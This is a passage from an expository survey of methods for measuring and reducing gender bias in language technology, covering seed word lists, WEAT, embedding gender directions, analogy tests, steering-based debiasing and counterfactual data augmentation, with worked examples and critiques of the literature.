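These lists have no family words or job titles, so a text about an actress and her mother would count as female only because of the word "her". Dhamala and colleagues added a second measure, based on word embeddings, to detect words indirectly related to a gender. The two measures sometimes gave different results. Of Wikipedia's sentences about industry and manufacturing, the word count labelled 23 male and 17 female, while one version of the embedding measure labelled 29 male and 36 female. With so few sentences, either majority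 could be due to chance.

*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), usually known as HELM, turns word counts into a score for unevenness. Its example has four short texts, three of them about a mathematician, with five masculine words and two feminine ones. The representation score is the average distance of the two shares from one half:

½ ( |5/7 − ½| + |2/7 − ½| ) = 0.214.

HELM measures a stereotyped association by counting only the gendered words that occur with a chosen word. "Mathematician" occurs with three masculine words and one feminine word, so the same formula gives 0.25. Both scores run from 0 for an even split to 0.5 when all the words belong to one gender. Neither score shows which gender is more common, since five feminine and two masculine words would also give 0.214. Both are based on the number of words rather than people, so two men and one woman produce three masculine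 words and one feminine word when one of the male mathematicians is referred to as both "his" and "he".

HELM warns that counts of gendered words are brittle, partly because of linguistic markedness. For example, "male nurse" adds a masculine word to the count, but "nurse" used for a woman adds no feminine word.

Researchers still count words using gendered lists. *Neuron-Level Interventions for Gendered and Gender-Neutral Generation in Language Models* (2026) uses a masculine list, a feminine list and a list of 112 gender-neutral terms. Its family words include "mom" and "mommy" but not the British "mum". A longer list would miss fewer words but could contain more mistakes. In its list for a collection of newspaper text, *Identifying and Reducing Gender Bias in Word-Level Language Models* (2019) puts "wife" among the masculine words and "husband" among the feminine ones, presumably because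 someone entered the pair in the wrong order.

### The Word Embedding Association Test

*Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, 2017) popularized the second use of seed lists. Its Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) adapts the Implicit Association Test, a psychological test of how quickly people pair concepts such as flowers and pleasantness. WEAT replaces reaction time with cosine similarity, which is 1 when two words' vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

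The test needs four lists. *X* and *Y* are the target words, for example science words and arts words. *A* and *B* are the attribute words, here masculine and feminine. The association score of a single target word *w* is

s(*w*, *A*, *B*) = mean of cos(*w*, *a*) over all *a* in *A* − mean of cos(*w*, *b*) over all *b* in *B*.

A positive score means that *w* is closer to the masculine words. The effect size compares the two target lists:

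*d* = [mean of s(*x*, *A*, *B*) over *X* − mean of s(*y*, *A*, *B*) over *Y*] / standard deviation of s(*w*, *A*, *B*) over all target words.

The effect size has a maximum of 2. A permutation test then divides the target words into two equal groups in every possible way. The p-value is the share of these divisions that give a larger difference than the original grouping does.

Caliskan and colleagues applied WEAT to an embedding trained on 840 billion tokens of web text. The gender tests used eight words per list. Science words were more masculine than arts words (*d* = 1.24), and so were mathematics words (1.06). Men's names were more strongly associated with career words, relative to family words, than women's names were (1.81). Psychologists conventionally call 0.8 a large effect, but Caliskan and colleagues stress that these figures are not comparable with those of human studies, because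 the "subjects" are words.

The permutation test only rearranges the target words already on the lists, so a low p-value is not evidence that another set of feminine words would give the same result.

### How one word can change the result

The similarities in this table are invented. The masculine list is "he, man". The feminine list is first "she, mother" and then "she, female".

| Target word | he | man | she | mother | female | Score with "mother" | Score with "female" |
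|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| chemistry | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.06 | 0.26 | +0.08 | −0.02 |
| biology | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.36 | +0.06 | −0.06 |
| poetry | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.14 | −0.02 | +0.02 |
| dance | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.12 | −0.08 | −0.02 |

With "mother", the science words average +0.07 and the arts words −0.05. Dividing the difference of 0.12 by the standard deviation of 0.064 gives *d* = 1.87, so science looks masculine. With "female" in the same embedding, the averages are −0.04 and 0 and *d* = −1.41, so science looks feminine. "Female" could be close to "biology" simply because scientists write about female mice.

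Four target words can be divided into two pairs in only six ways. With "mother", no other division gives a larger difference than the actual one, so the p-value is 0, but any given division would give the largest difference one time in six by chance. Lists of eight words allow 12,870 divisions and also reduce the influence of each seed word. Even so, *A Bayesian approach to uncertainty in word embedding bias estimation* (2023) criticises studies of this kind for using small lists, and many of them for having no neutral words as a comparison.

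*Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations* (Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst, 2019) shows with real embeddings that changing the attribute words can reverse a result. "Door" was more masculine than "curtain" when the attribute words were "masculine" and "feminine", but more feminine when they were "man" and "woman". The paper overstates the case in calling both results highly significant. With one word in each target list, there are only two ways to divide the target words, so the p-value can only be 0 or 0.5. The effect size is also always 2 or −2, however small the difference in similarity. The reversal is still a reason to be cautious about relying on very short lists.

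### Word frequency and second meanings

Ethayarajh and colleagues also proved that WEAT can find an association where the underlying text has none, if the masculine and feminine words differ in frequency. In the embeddings they studied, the length of a word's vector (its list of numbers) depends on the word's frequency, and the cosine similarity that WEAT uses divides by this length. Suppose "door" has a value of 0.6 with both "man" and "woman" before this division, and its own vector has length 1. If the vector for "man" has length 3 and the one for "woman" has length 2, the similarities are 0.2 and 0.3, so "door" looks feminine.

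Ethayarajh and colleagues think this rarely matters for gender, because words like "man" and "woman" are about equally common in most corpora. Pronouns are less evenly matched, as the earlier counts of training data showed. But a word vector's squared length varies only with the logarithm of the word's frequency, so even a threefold difference in frequency may have little effect. The proof also assumes that the embedding reproduces the statistics of the text perfectly, and it shows that the error can happen without establishing how large it usually is.

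*Negative Associations in Word Embeddings Predict anti-Black Bias Across Regions* (2022) used WEAT on social media posts from different parts of the United States, and the anti-Black bias that WEAT detected was entirely an artefact of word frequency. Names common among Black Americans are rarer where fewer Black people live, and in word embeddings a word's frequency tends to distort how positive it appears. The study was about race, but the same could happen with feminine words in a corpus that seldom mentions women.

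Ambiguous words cause another kind of error. A word list for Wikipedia text in *Identifying and Reducing Gender Bias in Word-Level Language Models* includes "Kings" and "Queens", which can also refer to a hockey team and a part of New York City. A word's usual meaning can also differ between kinds of text. In *Measuring Gender Bias in Word Embeddings across Domains*, Chaloner and Maldonado (2019) ran WEAT with the same lists on embeddings from four sources. In the table, a positive effect size means that the first group of target words is more masculine, and an asterisk marks a statistically significant result. The two biomedical columns differ in the number of neighbouring words used to train the embedding.

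| Target words | Google News | Twitter | Biomedical, 2 words | Biomedical, 30 words | GAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Career and family | 1.37* | 1.31* | −0.42 | 0.67 | 1.44* |
| Mathematics and arts | 1.02* | 0.65 | −1.40 | −1.20 | 1.04 |
| Science and arts | 1.25* | 0.74 | −0.98 | −0.37 | 0.71 |
| Intelligence and appearance | 0.98* | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.36 | −0.64 |
| Strength and weakness | 0.89* | 0.20 | 0.48 | 0.72* | 0.77* |

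Chaloner and Maldonado conclude that the biomedical texts show the least bias. But their test detects only differences in the stereotypical direction, and −1.40 is a large difference in the opposite direction, meaning that the mathematics words were more strongly associated with women than the arts words were. This may have little to do with mathematics or the arts. The arts list includes "novel" and "literature", which in a biomedical paper usually mean "new" and "earlier research", and the mathematics list includes "addition", as in "in addition".

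GAP, a collection of Wikipedia passages with equal numbers of "he" and "she", is so small that it lacks 21 of the 25 intelligence words and 18 of the 25 appearance words. The score of −0.64 is therefore based on the remaining 11 words.

### Where published lists come from

In *Bad Seeds*, the most thorough study of seed lists, Antoniak and Mimno (2021) collected 178 lists from 18 highly cited papers on measuring bias and traced where the words came from. Several of the papers took words from more than one source.

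| Source of the words | Papers |
|---|---|
| The texts under study | 7 |
| Earlier research on bias in NLP | 7 |
| Psychology and other social sciences | 6 |
| The researchers' own choice | 5 |
| Dictionaries and similar resources | 3 |
| Crowd workers | 2 |
| Population data, such as a census | 2 |

Every source of word lists has its own risks. Crowd workers may write popular stereotypes into a list, and population data are mostly American even when the texts are not. Reusing a list makes studies easier to compare, but its words may be rare or have another meaning in the new texts. Antoniak and Mimno also found that some lists were only in researchers' code, and in one case they could not find the full list at all.

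### Six lists for women

Antoniak and Mimno then imagined a scholar who wants to know whether book reviews portray women more negatively in some genres than in others. They trained embeddings on Goodreads reviews, 197,000 of romances and 136,000 of history books and biographies. They measured how similar each of six published lists was to an average of 25 unpleasant words, such as "poverty", "cancer" and "prison".

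The six lists gave consistent scores for romance reviews but widely varying scores for history and biography reviews. The two genres looked much the same with some lists and clearly different with others, so the scholar's conclusion would depend on which paper the list came from. An embedding trained on a much larger collection of news articles showed similar variation.

The lists differ in length and in the kinds of words they contain. One has basic words such as "woman" and "she". Another includes "queen" and "witch", and a third has "nun", "widow" and "coquette". In history books, "queen" and "widow" probably appear near words about war and death more often than "she" does. This could explain part of the variation, but Antoniak and Mimno did not test it.

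The sixth list makes the comparison less fair because it consists of 20 jobs and roles stereotypically linked to women, such as "nanny", "librarians" and "secretary", rather than words for women. It measures a different concept, so its results should differ anyway. Differences among the results from the other five lists are better evidence that the choice of list matters.

In *[Re] Badder Seeds* (van der Togt, Tiyavorabun and colleagues, 2022), another team repeated the study. They had the published lists but not the original code, so they rewrote the code from the paper's description and emails with Antoniak. Some basic figures did not match, such as the number of different words in the Wikipedia texts, which was 228,318 in their count and 546,828 in the original paper. The main finding still held, as the six lists again gave widely different scores. Because the team used the same texts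 and lists, this is good evidence that the original result was not a programming error, but little evidence about other texts.

### Faults in definitions, words and whole lists

Antoniak and Mimno sort the faults they found into three groups. The first is faulty definitions. A list may oversimplify a concept, as when it treats gender as two opposite extremes, or it may mix in a second concept. For example, the standard unpleasant words include "cancer", so women will seem more "unpleasant" if a collection of texts discusses cancer more often in connection with women.

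The frequency, part of speech and type of each word in a list all matter. Antoniak and Mimno cite a 2019 study by Sedoc and Ungar in which names and pronouns gave different results, and some lists turned out to measure age instead of gender.

The last group concerns whole lists: their length, how researchers match the words of one list with those of the other, and how similar the two lists are. To test similarity, Antoniak and Mimno drew a line between the average positions of two lists, ranked the whole vocabulary along it and measured how far apart the two lists ended up, on a scale from 0 to 1. Two lists of eight words each, including "sister, mother, aunt" and "brother, father, uncle", scored 0.91. Two much longer lists, which include "countrywoman, sororal, witches" and "countryman, fraternal, wizards", scored 0.38, so adding gendered words does not necessarily make a list better. The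 lowest score was 0.05, for two lists of surnames meant to represent Black and white Americans, which share 19 of their 20 names.

Van der Togt and colleagues also found that similar lists are harder to tell apart. In their embedding of *New York Times* articles, the family words scored 0.97, but men's names such as "John" and "Paul" and women's names such as "Amy" and "Joan" scored only 0.09. Antoniak and Mimno had also found that a second method, based on matched pairs of words, worked less well for similar lists. This did not generalise to the book reviews, where the relationship was absent or slightly reversed.

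Antoniak and Mimno recommend that researchers trace the origin of a list, publish it in full with reasons, and compare it with alternatives. *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* (2026) makes such a comparison. Its main analysis uses 21 words for each gender, and it repeats that analysis with one list of only pronouns and family or role nouns and another of only first names.

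### Lists that include bodies or stereotypes

Some widely used lists include words for body parts and hormones. In 2018, Jieyu Zhao and colleagues published two long lists of words "associated with gender by definition", including "uterus", "penis" and "testosterone". Devinney and colleagues object that these words are not gendered by definition. Some men have a uterus and some women do not, so a list that treats the word as meaning "woman" builds in the assumption that bodies determine gender. A study that uses only two genders could still include trans women and men, but using such a list excludes them.

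Researchers have continued the practice despite the objection. *Conceptor-Aided Debiasing of Large Language Models* (2022) reuses the lists in a set of 388 words that includes "testosterone", "womb" and "beards". The feminine words in *Collapsed Language Models Promote Fairness* (2024) include "uterus", "vagina" and "lesbian", as well as "hens" and "doe". In the 2026 study with 21 words for each gender, the feminine list has "pregnant" where the masculine list has "his".

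Even if these words mostly occur in texts about women, that does not make them feminine by definition. Devinney and colleagues accept that such statistical associations can be strong, and in Antoniak and Mimno's embedding of *New York Times* articles, "pregnant" was among the words closest to the feminine end of the scale. The words also cause a practical problem, because a feminine list with "uterus" and "vagina" will be close to medical vocabulary in any embedding. A test of whether women are associated with illness would then partly measure whether medical texts discuss anatomy.

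A list can also contain the stereotype it is supposed to detect. The "domestic work" list in Empath, a text-analysis tool from 2016, includes "mom" and "mum" along with "laundry" and "vacuum". Anyone who uses it to test whether a text associates women with housework will find some association even if no woman in the text does any, because "mom" is close to other words for women. Empath's list for ugliness includes "fat" and "wrinkled", so it can make texts about heavier or older people look hostile. Antoniak and Mimno accept that researchers may include such words on purpose, for example to study the stereotype, as long as they say so.

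### The case for a fixed list

Despite these faults, a fixed list has advantages. Counting words takes very little computation, so HELM could apply its lists to every test in which a model writes text. The counts are also exactly repeatable. A language model used as a judge might identify gender more accurately, but its developer can change or withdraw it, and nobody can fully inspect why it produced a given label. Anyone can read a published list and spot errors, such as "wife" in the wrong column. Van der Togt and colleagues could repeat *Bad Seeds* without its code partly because the lists were public.

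There is also some evidence that good lists measure something real. Caliskan and colleagues measured how close the names of 50 occupations were to feminine words, and found a correlation of 0.90 with the share of women in each occupation in the United States. A measure that depended mainly on which words happened to be chosen would be unlikely to match independent statistics so well.

Repeatable results can still be wrong, because a bad word list produces the same error every time. Antoniak and Mimno call seed lists "brittle but unavoidable" in the methods they examined. The most reasonable approach is to use several lists made for different purposes and trust only the results that appear with all of them.

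### What word lists can detect

When used carefully, word lists are suited to questions about groups in large amounts of text. They can reveal under-representation, such as when a model generates far more masculine than feminine words, and stereotyped associations, such as when science words are consistently closer to masculine words than to feminine ones.

Word lists used for counting miss gender that a text conveys without a listed word. In "Margaret chaired the meeting", the name suggests a woman, but the sentence contains no word from any of the counting lists described above. The counts also provide little information about individuals, because they do not link words to people.

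Most lists leave out nonbinary people, and adding a third list of neutral words does not solve this, because a word such as "parent" can refer to anyone. When Devinney and colleagues studied news articles in earlier work, they included a category for people who were gendered but neither women nor men. That category consisted mainly of groups of women and men together, because the articles hardly mentioned nonbinary people, so the researchers had to find other texts.

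Word lists are weakest at recognising harm, because harm depends on what a sentence means. A word count gives the same result for "Women belong in the kitchen" and "Nobody should tell women that they belong in the kitchen", because each has one feminine word and one mention of a kitchen.

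## Word pairs and the gender direction in embeddings

Using a word pair requires a stronger assumption than using a seed list: the two words must mean the same thing except for gender. If that is true of "mother" and "father", subtracting one vector from the other cancels what the words have in common and leaves only gender. In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) combined ten such pairs into a gender direction, a line through a word embedding that is taken to run from masculine to feminine. Of the 176 papers that Devinney and colleagues surveyed, 24 measured bias with such a direction.

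### From ten pairs to one axis

The embedding was trained on Google News articles and represented each word with 300 numbers. Three of the ten pairs were pronouns (she/he, her/his and herself/himself), two were family words (mother/father and daughter/son) and one was a pair of first names (Mary/John). The other four were woman/man, girl/boy, female/male and gal/guy. Bolukbasi and colleagues used several pairs because any single pair can be misleading. For example, "man" is also a verb ("man the station") and an exclamation.

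For a pair with vectors *x* and *y*, the midpoint is

*μ* = (*x* + *y*) / 2.

Subtracting the midpoint from each word's vector leaves two opposite vectors, (*x* − *y*)/2 and −(*x* − *y*)/2. For "mother" and "father", this should remove parenthood, which both words share.

Principal component analysis (PCA) then finds the line along which the remaining vectors vary most. It does so by adding up the products of their coordinates in a matrix:

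*C* = Σ ½ [ (*x* − *μ*)(*x* − *μ*)ᵀ + (*y* − *μ*)(*y* − *μ*)ᵀ ],

where the sum runs over all the pairs. The main axis of *C*, scaled to length 1, is the gender direction *g*. The score of any other word *w*, also scaled to length 1, is its projection onto that axis:

score(*w*) = *w* · *g*.

Multiplying the matching coordinates of the word vector *w* and the gender direction *g*, then adding the results, gives the score. If *g* points towards the feminine words, a positive score means that *w* lies on the feminine side.

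Here is an invented example with two coordinates instead of 300. For simplicity, the words in the pairs are not scaled to length 1.

| Pair | Feminine word | Masculine word | Midpoint | Feminine word minus midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| she / he | (5, 3) | (−1, 1) | (2, 2) | (3, 1) |
| woman / man | (4, 4) | (−2, 6) | (1, 5) | (3, −1) |
| mother / father | (5, 7) | (−3, 7) | (1, 7) | (4, 0) |

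In the last column, the squares of the first coordinates add up to 34 and those of the second to 2. The products of the two coordinates (3, −3 and 0) add up to 0, so the main axis is horizontal: *g* = (1, 0). It accounts for 34/36, or 94%, of the variation. If "nurse" is at (0.6, 0.8) and "teacher" at (0, 1), their scores are 0.6 and 0. "Teacher" would have scored 0.32 if she/he were the only pair, and −0.32 if woman/man were the only pair.

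In the real embedding, one axis also accounted for most of the variation among the ten pairs, far more than any axis did for ten random vectors. Bolukbasi and colleagues summarise the bias of a whole embedding by averaging the absolute values of the scores for words that should be gender-neutral. The average for 327 occupations was 0.08.

They also scored occupations using only the line from "he" to "she". "Homemaker", "nurse" and "receptionist" were the most feminine, and "maestro", "skipper" and "protege" the most masculine. The scores had a correlation of 0.51 with American crowd workers' ratings of how stereotyped each occupation is, and 0.81 with scores from an embedding trained on web pages by another method, so the pattern is not limited to Google News.

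### Analogy tests

The paper's title comes from an analogy test, which asks an embedding to complete "man is to computer programmer as woman is to X". For "*a* is to *b* as *c* is to X", the usual method chooses the word *d* with the highest value of

cos(*d*, *c*) − cos(*d*, *a*) + cos(*d*, *b*).

The word that completes the analogy "man is to computer programmer as woman is to x" should be similar to "woman" and "computer programmer" but not to "man". In the embedding, that word was "homemaker", and the result became one of the best-known examples of bias in language technology.

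However, standard software for this test excludes the three input words from the possible answers. Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2019) removed this rule in *Fair is Better than Sensational* and repeated some famous questions on the same embedding.

| Question | Answer with the rule | Answer without the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Man is to doctor as woman is to X | gynecologist | doctor |
| He is to doctor as she is to X | nurse | doctor |
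| Man is to computer programmer as woman is to X | homemaker | computer programmer |

The rule prevented the embedding from returning the unbiased answer. Bolukbasi and colleagues mention the rule in an appendix, where they explain that the closest word is often the input word itself.

The answers without the rule are not good evidence of fairness either. Removing the rule reduced accuracy on a standard set of analogies from 74% to 21%, mostly because the method repeated an input word, as in "man is to king as woman is to king". The same tendency makes the method likely to complete "man is to doctor as woman is to" with "doctor", whether or not the embedding is biased.

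Zhang, Sneyd and Stevenson (2020), in *Robustness and Reliability of Gender Bias Assessment in Word Embeddings*, attribute the "homemaker" result to the similarity of the vectors for "man" and "woman". When two vectors are nearly the same, subtracting one and adding the other changes little, so the answer depends mainly on which words were already close to "computer programmer".

Bolukbasi and colleagues also developed a method that searches for pairs of words whose vector difference is nearly parallel to the difference between "she" and "he". It does not require choosing an occupation in advance. At least half of the crowd workers judged 29 of the top 150 pairs to be stereotypes, such as sewing and carpentry, and 72 to be appropriate, such as queen and king. This method cannot pair "doctor" with "doctor" either, because a vector minus itself is zero and has no direction.

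Its results also depend on settings such as vocabulary size. When Nissim and colleagues used it to complete "man is to doctor as woman is to X", the answer was "nurse" with a vocabulary of the 10,000 most common words, "midwife" with 50,000 and "gynecologist" with 100,000. "Gynecologist" could reflect the gender of the patients rather than a stereotype about who becomes a doctor.

Researchers can also choose which answers to report. Nissim and colleagues describe a 2019 paper on racial bias in which Thomas Manzini and colleagues accidentally asked one of their analogy questions backwards. Manzini's team looked further down the list of answers and still found an example that seemed to confirm the bias they expected. Analogies can illustrate an association, but they are a poor way to measure one. Projection scores avoid the problem with input words, but they still depend on which word pairs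 are used.

### Do the pairs differ only in gender?

Devinney and colleagues give "bachelor" and "spinster" as a pair that fails the test. "Spinster" is an insult and "bachelor" is not, and "bachelor" also refers to a university degree. Subtracting one word's vector from the other's therefore captures these differences as well as gender. They also object that Bolukbasi and colleagues counted "she is to ovarian cancer as he is to prostate cancer" as an appropriate analogy, because the two are different diseases and some men have ovaries.

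Even ordinary pairs are imperfect. "Grandfather" is also a verb, as in "to grandfather a regulation", and "babysit" is much closer to "grandmother" than to "grandfather". Bolukbasi and colleagues found that "male" and "female" were both on the feminine side of their axis, though "female" was further along. They suggest that phrases such as "male nurse" could be the reason. They combine ten pairs because the differences between paired words are not parallel in practice.

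Zhang and colleagues measured how much the choice of pair matters by scoring 320 occupations with each of the ten pairs separately. Agreement among the pairs on whether an occupation was masculine or feminine was only moderate, with a kappa of 0.45 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level). Only about a quarter of the occupations were classified the same way with every pair. On a closely related measure, "surgeon" was masculine with she/he but feminine with woman/man. The plural "surgeons" was feminine even with she/he.

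These results are a strong argument against relying on one pair. They provide less evidence about the combined axis, which Zhang and colleagues did not test. Averaging may cancel some faults of individual pairs, but not a fault that most pairs share.

Antoniak and Mimno tested whether it matters how the words are paired by keeping the same ten feminine and ten masculine words but shuffling the partners, so that "she" might be paired with "father". In the invented example above, pairing "she" with "man", "woman" with "father" and "mother" with "he" reduces the main axis's share of the variation from 94% to 72%, because the differences between paired words now include more than gender.

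The results were similar in their embedding of *New York Times* articles. One axis clearly dominated with the original pairs, but none did after shuffling, and "son", "father", "mother" and "aunt" were all near the same end of the main axis. Matching the words correctly therefore isolates something that random matching does not.

Social class pairs gave the opposite result. When Antoniak and Mimno shuffled pairs such as "richest" and "poorest", the main axis accounted for more of the variation. Shuffling lists of names made no significant difference. A dominant axis therefore does not prove that the pairs have captured the intended concept, since badly matched pairs can produce an even stronger one.

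The words at the ends of an axis are a better guide to what it measures. With the original gender pairs, the masculine end of the *New York Times* axis included "his" and "himself", but also "baseball", "pitching" and the surname of the pitcher Noah Syndergaard. The articles were from April to June 2016, during the baseball season. A word could therefore score as masculine on this axis only because it often appears in sports reports.

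### What remains after the direction is removed

Bolukbasi and colleagues also used the direction to change the embedding. For words that should be neutral, such as "nurse", they subtracted the part that lies along the axis and scaled the result back to length 1:

*w*′ = (*w* − (*w* · *g*)*g*) / ‖*w* − (*w* · *g*)*g*‖.

They left the gender of words such as "queen" in place but adjusted pairs like "grandmother" and "grandfather" so that every neutral word was equally close to both. The share of the top 150 analogies that crowd workers judged to be stereotypes fell from 19% to 6%, and performance on standard word similarity tests barely declined.

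In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) showed that much of the bias remained. They took the 500 most feminine and 500 most masculine words by the original scores, excluding words like "mother" that are gendered by definition. A program then sorted the words into two groups by similarity, without any information about gender. They ran the same test on an embedding by Jieyu Zhao and colleagues, who had tried to confine gender to a single coordinate during training so that users could delete that coordinate.

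In another test, a classifier learned from 1,000 words to predict whether a word had originally been masculine or feminine, and then made predictions for 4,000 others. Guessing would be right half the time in both tests.

| Embedding | Sorting accuracy before | Sorting accuracy after | Classifier accuracy before | Classifier accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bolukbasi and colleagues | 99.9% | 92.5% | 98.3% | 88.9% |
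| Zhao and colleagues | 100% | 85.6% | 98.7% | 96.5% |

For Zhao and colleagues' embedding, "before" means an ordinary embedding trained on the same text.

Removing the gender direction barely moves most words. An occupation with the average score of 0.08 has less than 1% of its squared length on that direction (0.08² = 0.0064). After the removal, "nurse" is no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it has barely moved, so it is still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher", which were also on the feminine side. Men's names were still more strongly associated with career words, relative to family words, than women's names were.

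Bolukbasi and colleagues knew about such links between neutral words and called them indirect bias. In the original embedding, for example, "receptionist" was much closer to "softball" than to "football". They reported that this association weakened after debiasing, but they had no reliable way to measure indirect bias overall.

If bias is defined as a score on one axis, removing the axis eliminates the bias by definition, and a score of zero afterwards confirms only that the subtraction worked. Gonen and Goldberg conclude that the direction can measure a word's association with gender but does not determine it. They worry that a program for screening résumés could learn to prefer words typical of men's résumés without using any explicitly gendered word.

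Some of what they recovered may be subject matter rather than gender. Their most masculine words include "rookie", "training camp" and "journeyman", and their most feminine ones include "bra" and "breastfeeding". A program could separate sport from clothing and childcare even in texts that treated women and men alike. The distinction may matter little in practice for the résumé screener, though, because preferring words about sport could still favour men.

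### Is one axis an adequate model of gender?

*Some Myths About Bias* (Calado, 2025) uses queer studies to criticise the assumptions behind these methods. One is that bias is categorical, so a single score can represent it. Such a score does not distinguish between stereotypes, insults and a lack of representation. "Delicate" is associated with femininity, but Calado argues that this association is harmful only when it leads to others that demean or restrict women, such as the idea that they need protection.

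The other assumption, which Calado calls zero-sum, is that masculine and feminine words are symmetrical and that researchers can remove bias by making them equal. This can fail for pairs like "bachelor" and "spinster", because "spinster" would be just as insulting even if every neutral word were equally close to both.

The arithmetic of a single pair imposes a symmetry of its own, since

*w* · (*she* − *he*) = *w* · *she* − *w* · *he*.

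A word's score depends only on the difference between its similarities to the two pronouns. If "parent" has a similarity of 0.5 with both pronouns and "gravel" has 0.05 with both, each scores 0, although "parent" is closely connected with people of both genders and "gravel" with neither. "Nonbinary" might also score about 0, and the axis would then not distinguish it from "gravel". Devinney and colleagues object to this use of masculine and feminine as opposite ends of a scale. Calado does not recommend abandoning the binary, however, and leaves non-binary identities to later work.

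The best defence of the gender direction is that a one-dimensional summary can be useful without being a theory of gender. Projecting "nurse" onto the direction measures whether an embedding places the word closer to "she" or to "he". Even Gonen and Goldberg call the direction "a great indicator of bias", though they say it does not capture all of the bias. These points support using the direction to detect whether a word is associated more with one of two genders, but not treating a score of zero as proof of neutrality or using the direction to decide how a system should represent everyone.

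### Gender directions inside current language models

In a language model, a word's internal representation changes with the sentence, so the difference between the two words in a pair is no longer fixed. An and colleagues therefore averaged each word's representation over 6,000 Wikipedia contexts. They used nine of Bolukbasi and colleagues' ten pairs, leaving out Mary/John because their study was about names. The main axis accounted for 32% to 42% of the variation among the pairs in four open models, compared with 18% for random pairs in one of them. This is a clear pattern, but more than half of the variation lay outside the axis.

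They then checked how much information the axis preserved about whether a first name is mostly female or male. For Llama-3.1-8B, a classifier was right 75.5% of the time using the full representation of the name and 75.2% using only its score on the axis. For Mistral-7B, accuracy fell from 74.0% to 67.8%. One number can retain most of the information about a two-way label, though the earlier name experiments showed that it only partly predicts biased answers.

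Many researchers now skip word pairs and collect two groups of texts instead. *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026) gives the standard formula, in which the direction is the difference between the average representations of the two groups:

*u* = mean(*A*) − mean(*B*).

Shuffling the pairs cannot affect this result, because an average does not depend on how items are paired. But any other difference between the groups also becomes part of the direction. *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026) extracts its feminine–masculine direction from sentences that ChatGPT wrote to reflect common gender stereotypes and traits. The audit pushes a model's internal state along this direction and checks whether its decisions change. If they do, the model may be responding to a trait such as gentleness rather than to gender. *Unsupervised Concept Vector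 Extraction for Bias Control in LLMs* (2025) uses the same sentences but replaces explicitly gendered words with neutral ones in half of them, which leaves the stereotyped traits as the main cue.

*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) provides the strongest evidence that such directions are useful. When Karvonen and Marks added realistic details such as a company's name and culture to hiring prompts, models developed racial and gender biases of up to 12% in interview rates, in favour of Black and female applicants. They then computed race and gender directions from a separate set of artificial examples and used them to edit the internal state of open models while the models processed real résumés.

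Setting the projection to zero, as Bolukbasi and colleagues did, badly damaged some models. Karvonen and Marks instead moved it to the midpoint *b* between the averages for the two groups. For an internal state *v* and a direction *u* of length 1, the edit amounts to

*v*′ = *v* + (*b* − *v* · *u*)*u*.

Bias fell to below 2.5% in every test and usually to below 1%. Karvonen and Marks measured interview decisions rather than scores on the axis, so this result is not true by definition, unlike a zero score after debiasing. The models may still have held some information about gender, but it had little effect on these decisions. Directions do not always transfer so well. Karvonen and Marks cite a 2025 study of race in two smaller models, in which a similar method removed about half of the bias and worked poorly with differently worded prompts.

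A single axis may also miss some associations. *Toward Localizing and Repairing Bias in Transformer Attention Heads* (2026) removes four dimensions from selected components of a model, and notes that removing only one would reproduce Bolukbasi and colleagues' approach. Removing more dimensions can remove more of these associations, but it also risks deleting more useful information.

Some of that information is about particular people. *Estimating Grammatical Gender Directions in Contextual Embeddings under Controlled and Natural Contexts* (2026) criticises early debiasing methods for treating every token alike, since a fixed subtraction cannot distinguish a stereotype from the gender of a specific person. Bolukbasi and colleagues partly avoided this by exempting words such as "queen". Karvonen and Marks's edit has no such exemption, which suits a yes-or-no hiring decision but could lead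 the model to use the wrong pronoun if it also had to write to the applicant's referees.

The choice of examples also remains a problem. *Is She Even Relevant?* (2026) trains a classifier to find the gender direction at successive stages of a model's training, using only words with unambiguous gender because other variation would add noise. This makes the direction clearer, but the direction may describe ambiguous words less well. The methods also still contrast two groups, so the midpoint that Karvonen and Marks use as neutral is halfway between women and men. Equal interview rates for women and men don't show how the edited model treats a non-binary applicant.

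## Swapping every gendered word in a text

A set of word pairs can also serve as a dictionary for swapping the gendered words in a text. Researchers add the rewritten text to a model's training data so that women and men appear in the same contexts, or they test a model by comparing its responses to the two versions.

### Counterfactual data augmentation

Lu, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Gender Bias in Neural Natural Language Processing*, called the training method counterfactual data augmentation. For each training example, a program looks up every word in a dictionary of pairs such as he/she and king/queen, replaces the words it finds and adds the rewritten copy to the data. The correct answer stays the same. If *D* is the original data, *x* a text, *y* its correct answer and *c*(*x*) the swapped text, the new data are

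*D*′ = *D* ∪ {(*c*(*x*), *y*) : (*x*, *y*) ∈ *D*}.

When the swapped text is added to the training data, a coreference system that learns from "The doctor ran because he is late" also learns from the same sentence with "she". The pronoun refers to the doctor in both, so the system is less likely to connect doctors with "he".

Lu and colleagues measured bias in two coreference systems as the average difference, over many occupations, between a system's score for linking the occupation to "he" and its score for linking it to "she". Training on both the original and the gender-swapped text reduced this difference by 66% in one system and 68% in the other. Their F1 scores changed by no more than 0.2 points.

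Swapping every listed word in the training data reduced measured bias by 85% in a small language model. Some of this reduction is expected, because the test sentences differ by the same he/she swap that the training data had balanced. The result is good evidence that the method works as designed, but weak evidence about any bias that the word list doesn't cover.

Jieyu Zhao and colleagues independently developed a similar method, described in *Gender Bias in Contextualized Word Embeddings* (2019). They also tried a version that doesn't require retraining the coreference system, in which a program swaps the gendered words in each test sentence, then averages the word representations of the original and swapped sentences.

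### Where the dictionary fails

An English pronoun can have more than one counterpart of the other gender. "Her" corresponds to "him" in "I saw her" but to "his" in "her car". A program that always replaced "her" with "his" would turn "her teacher was proud of her" into "his teacher was proud of his". Lu and colleagues avoid this by using part-of-speech tags, which label each word's grammatical role. "His" can likewise become either "her" or "hers".

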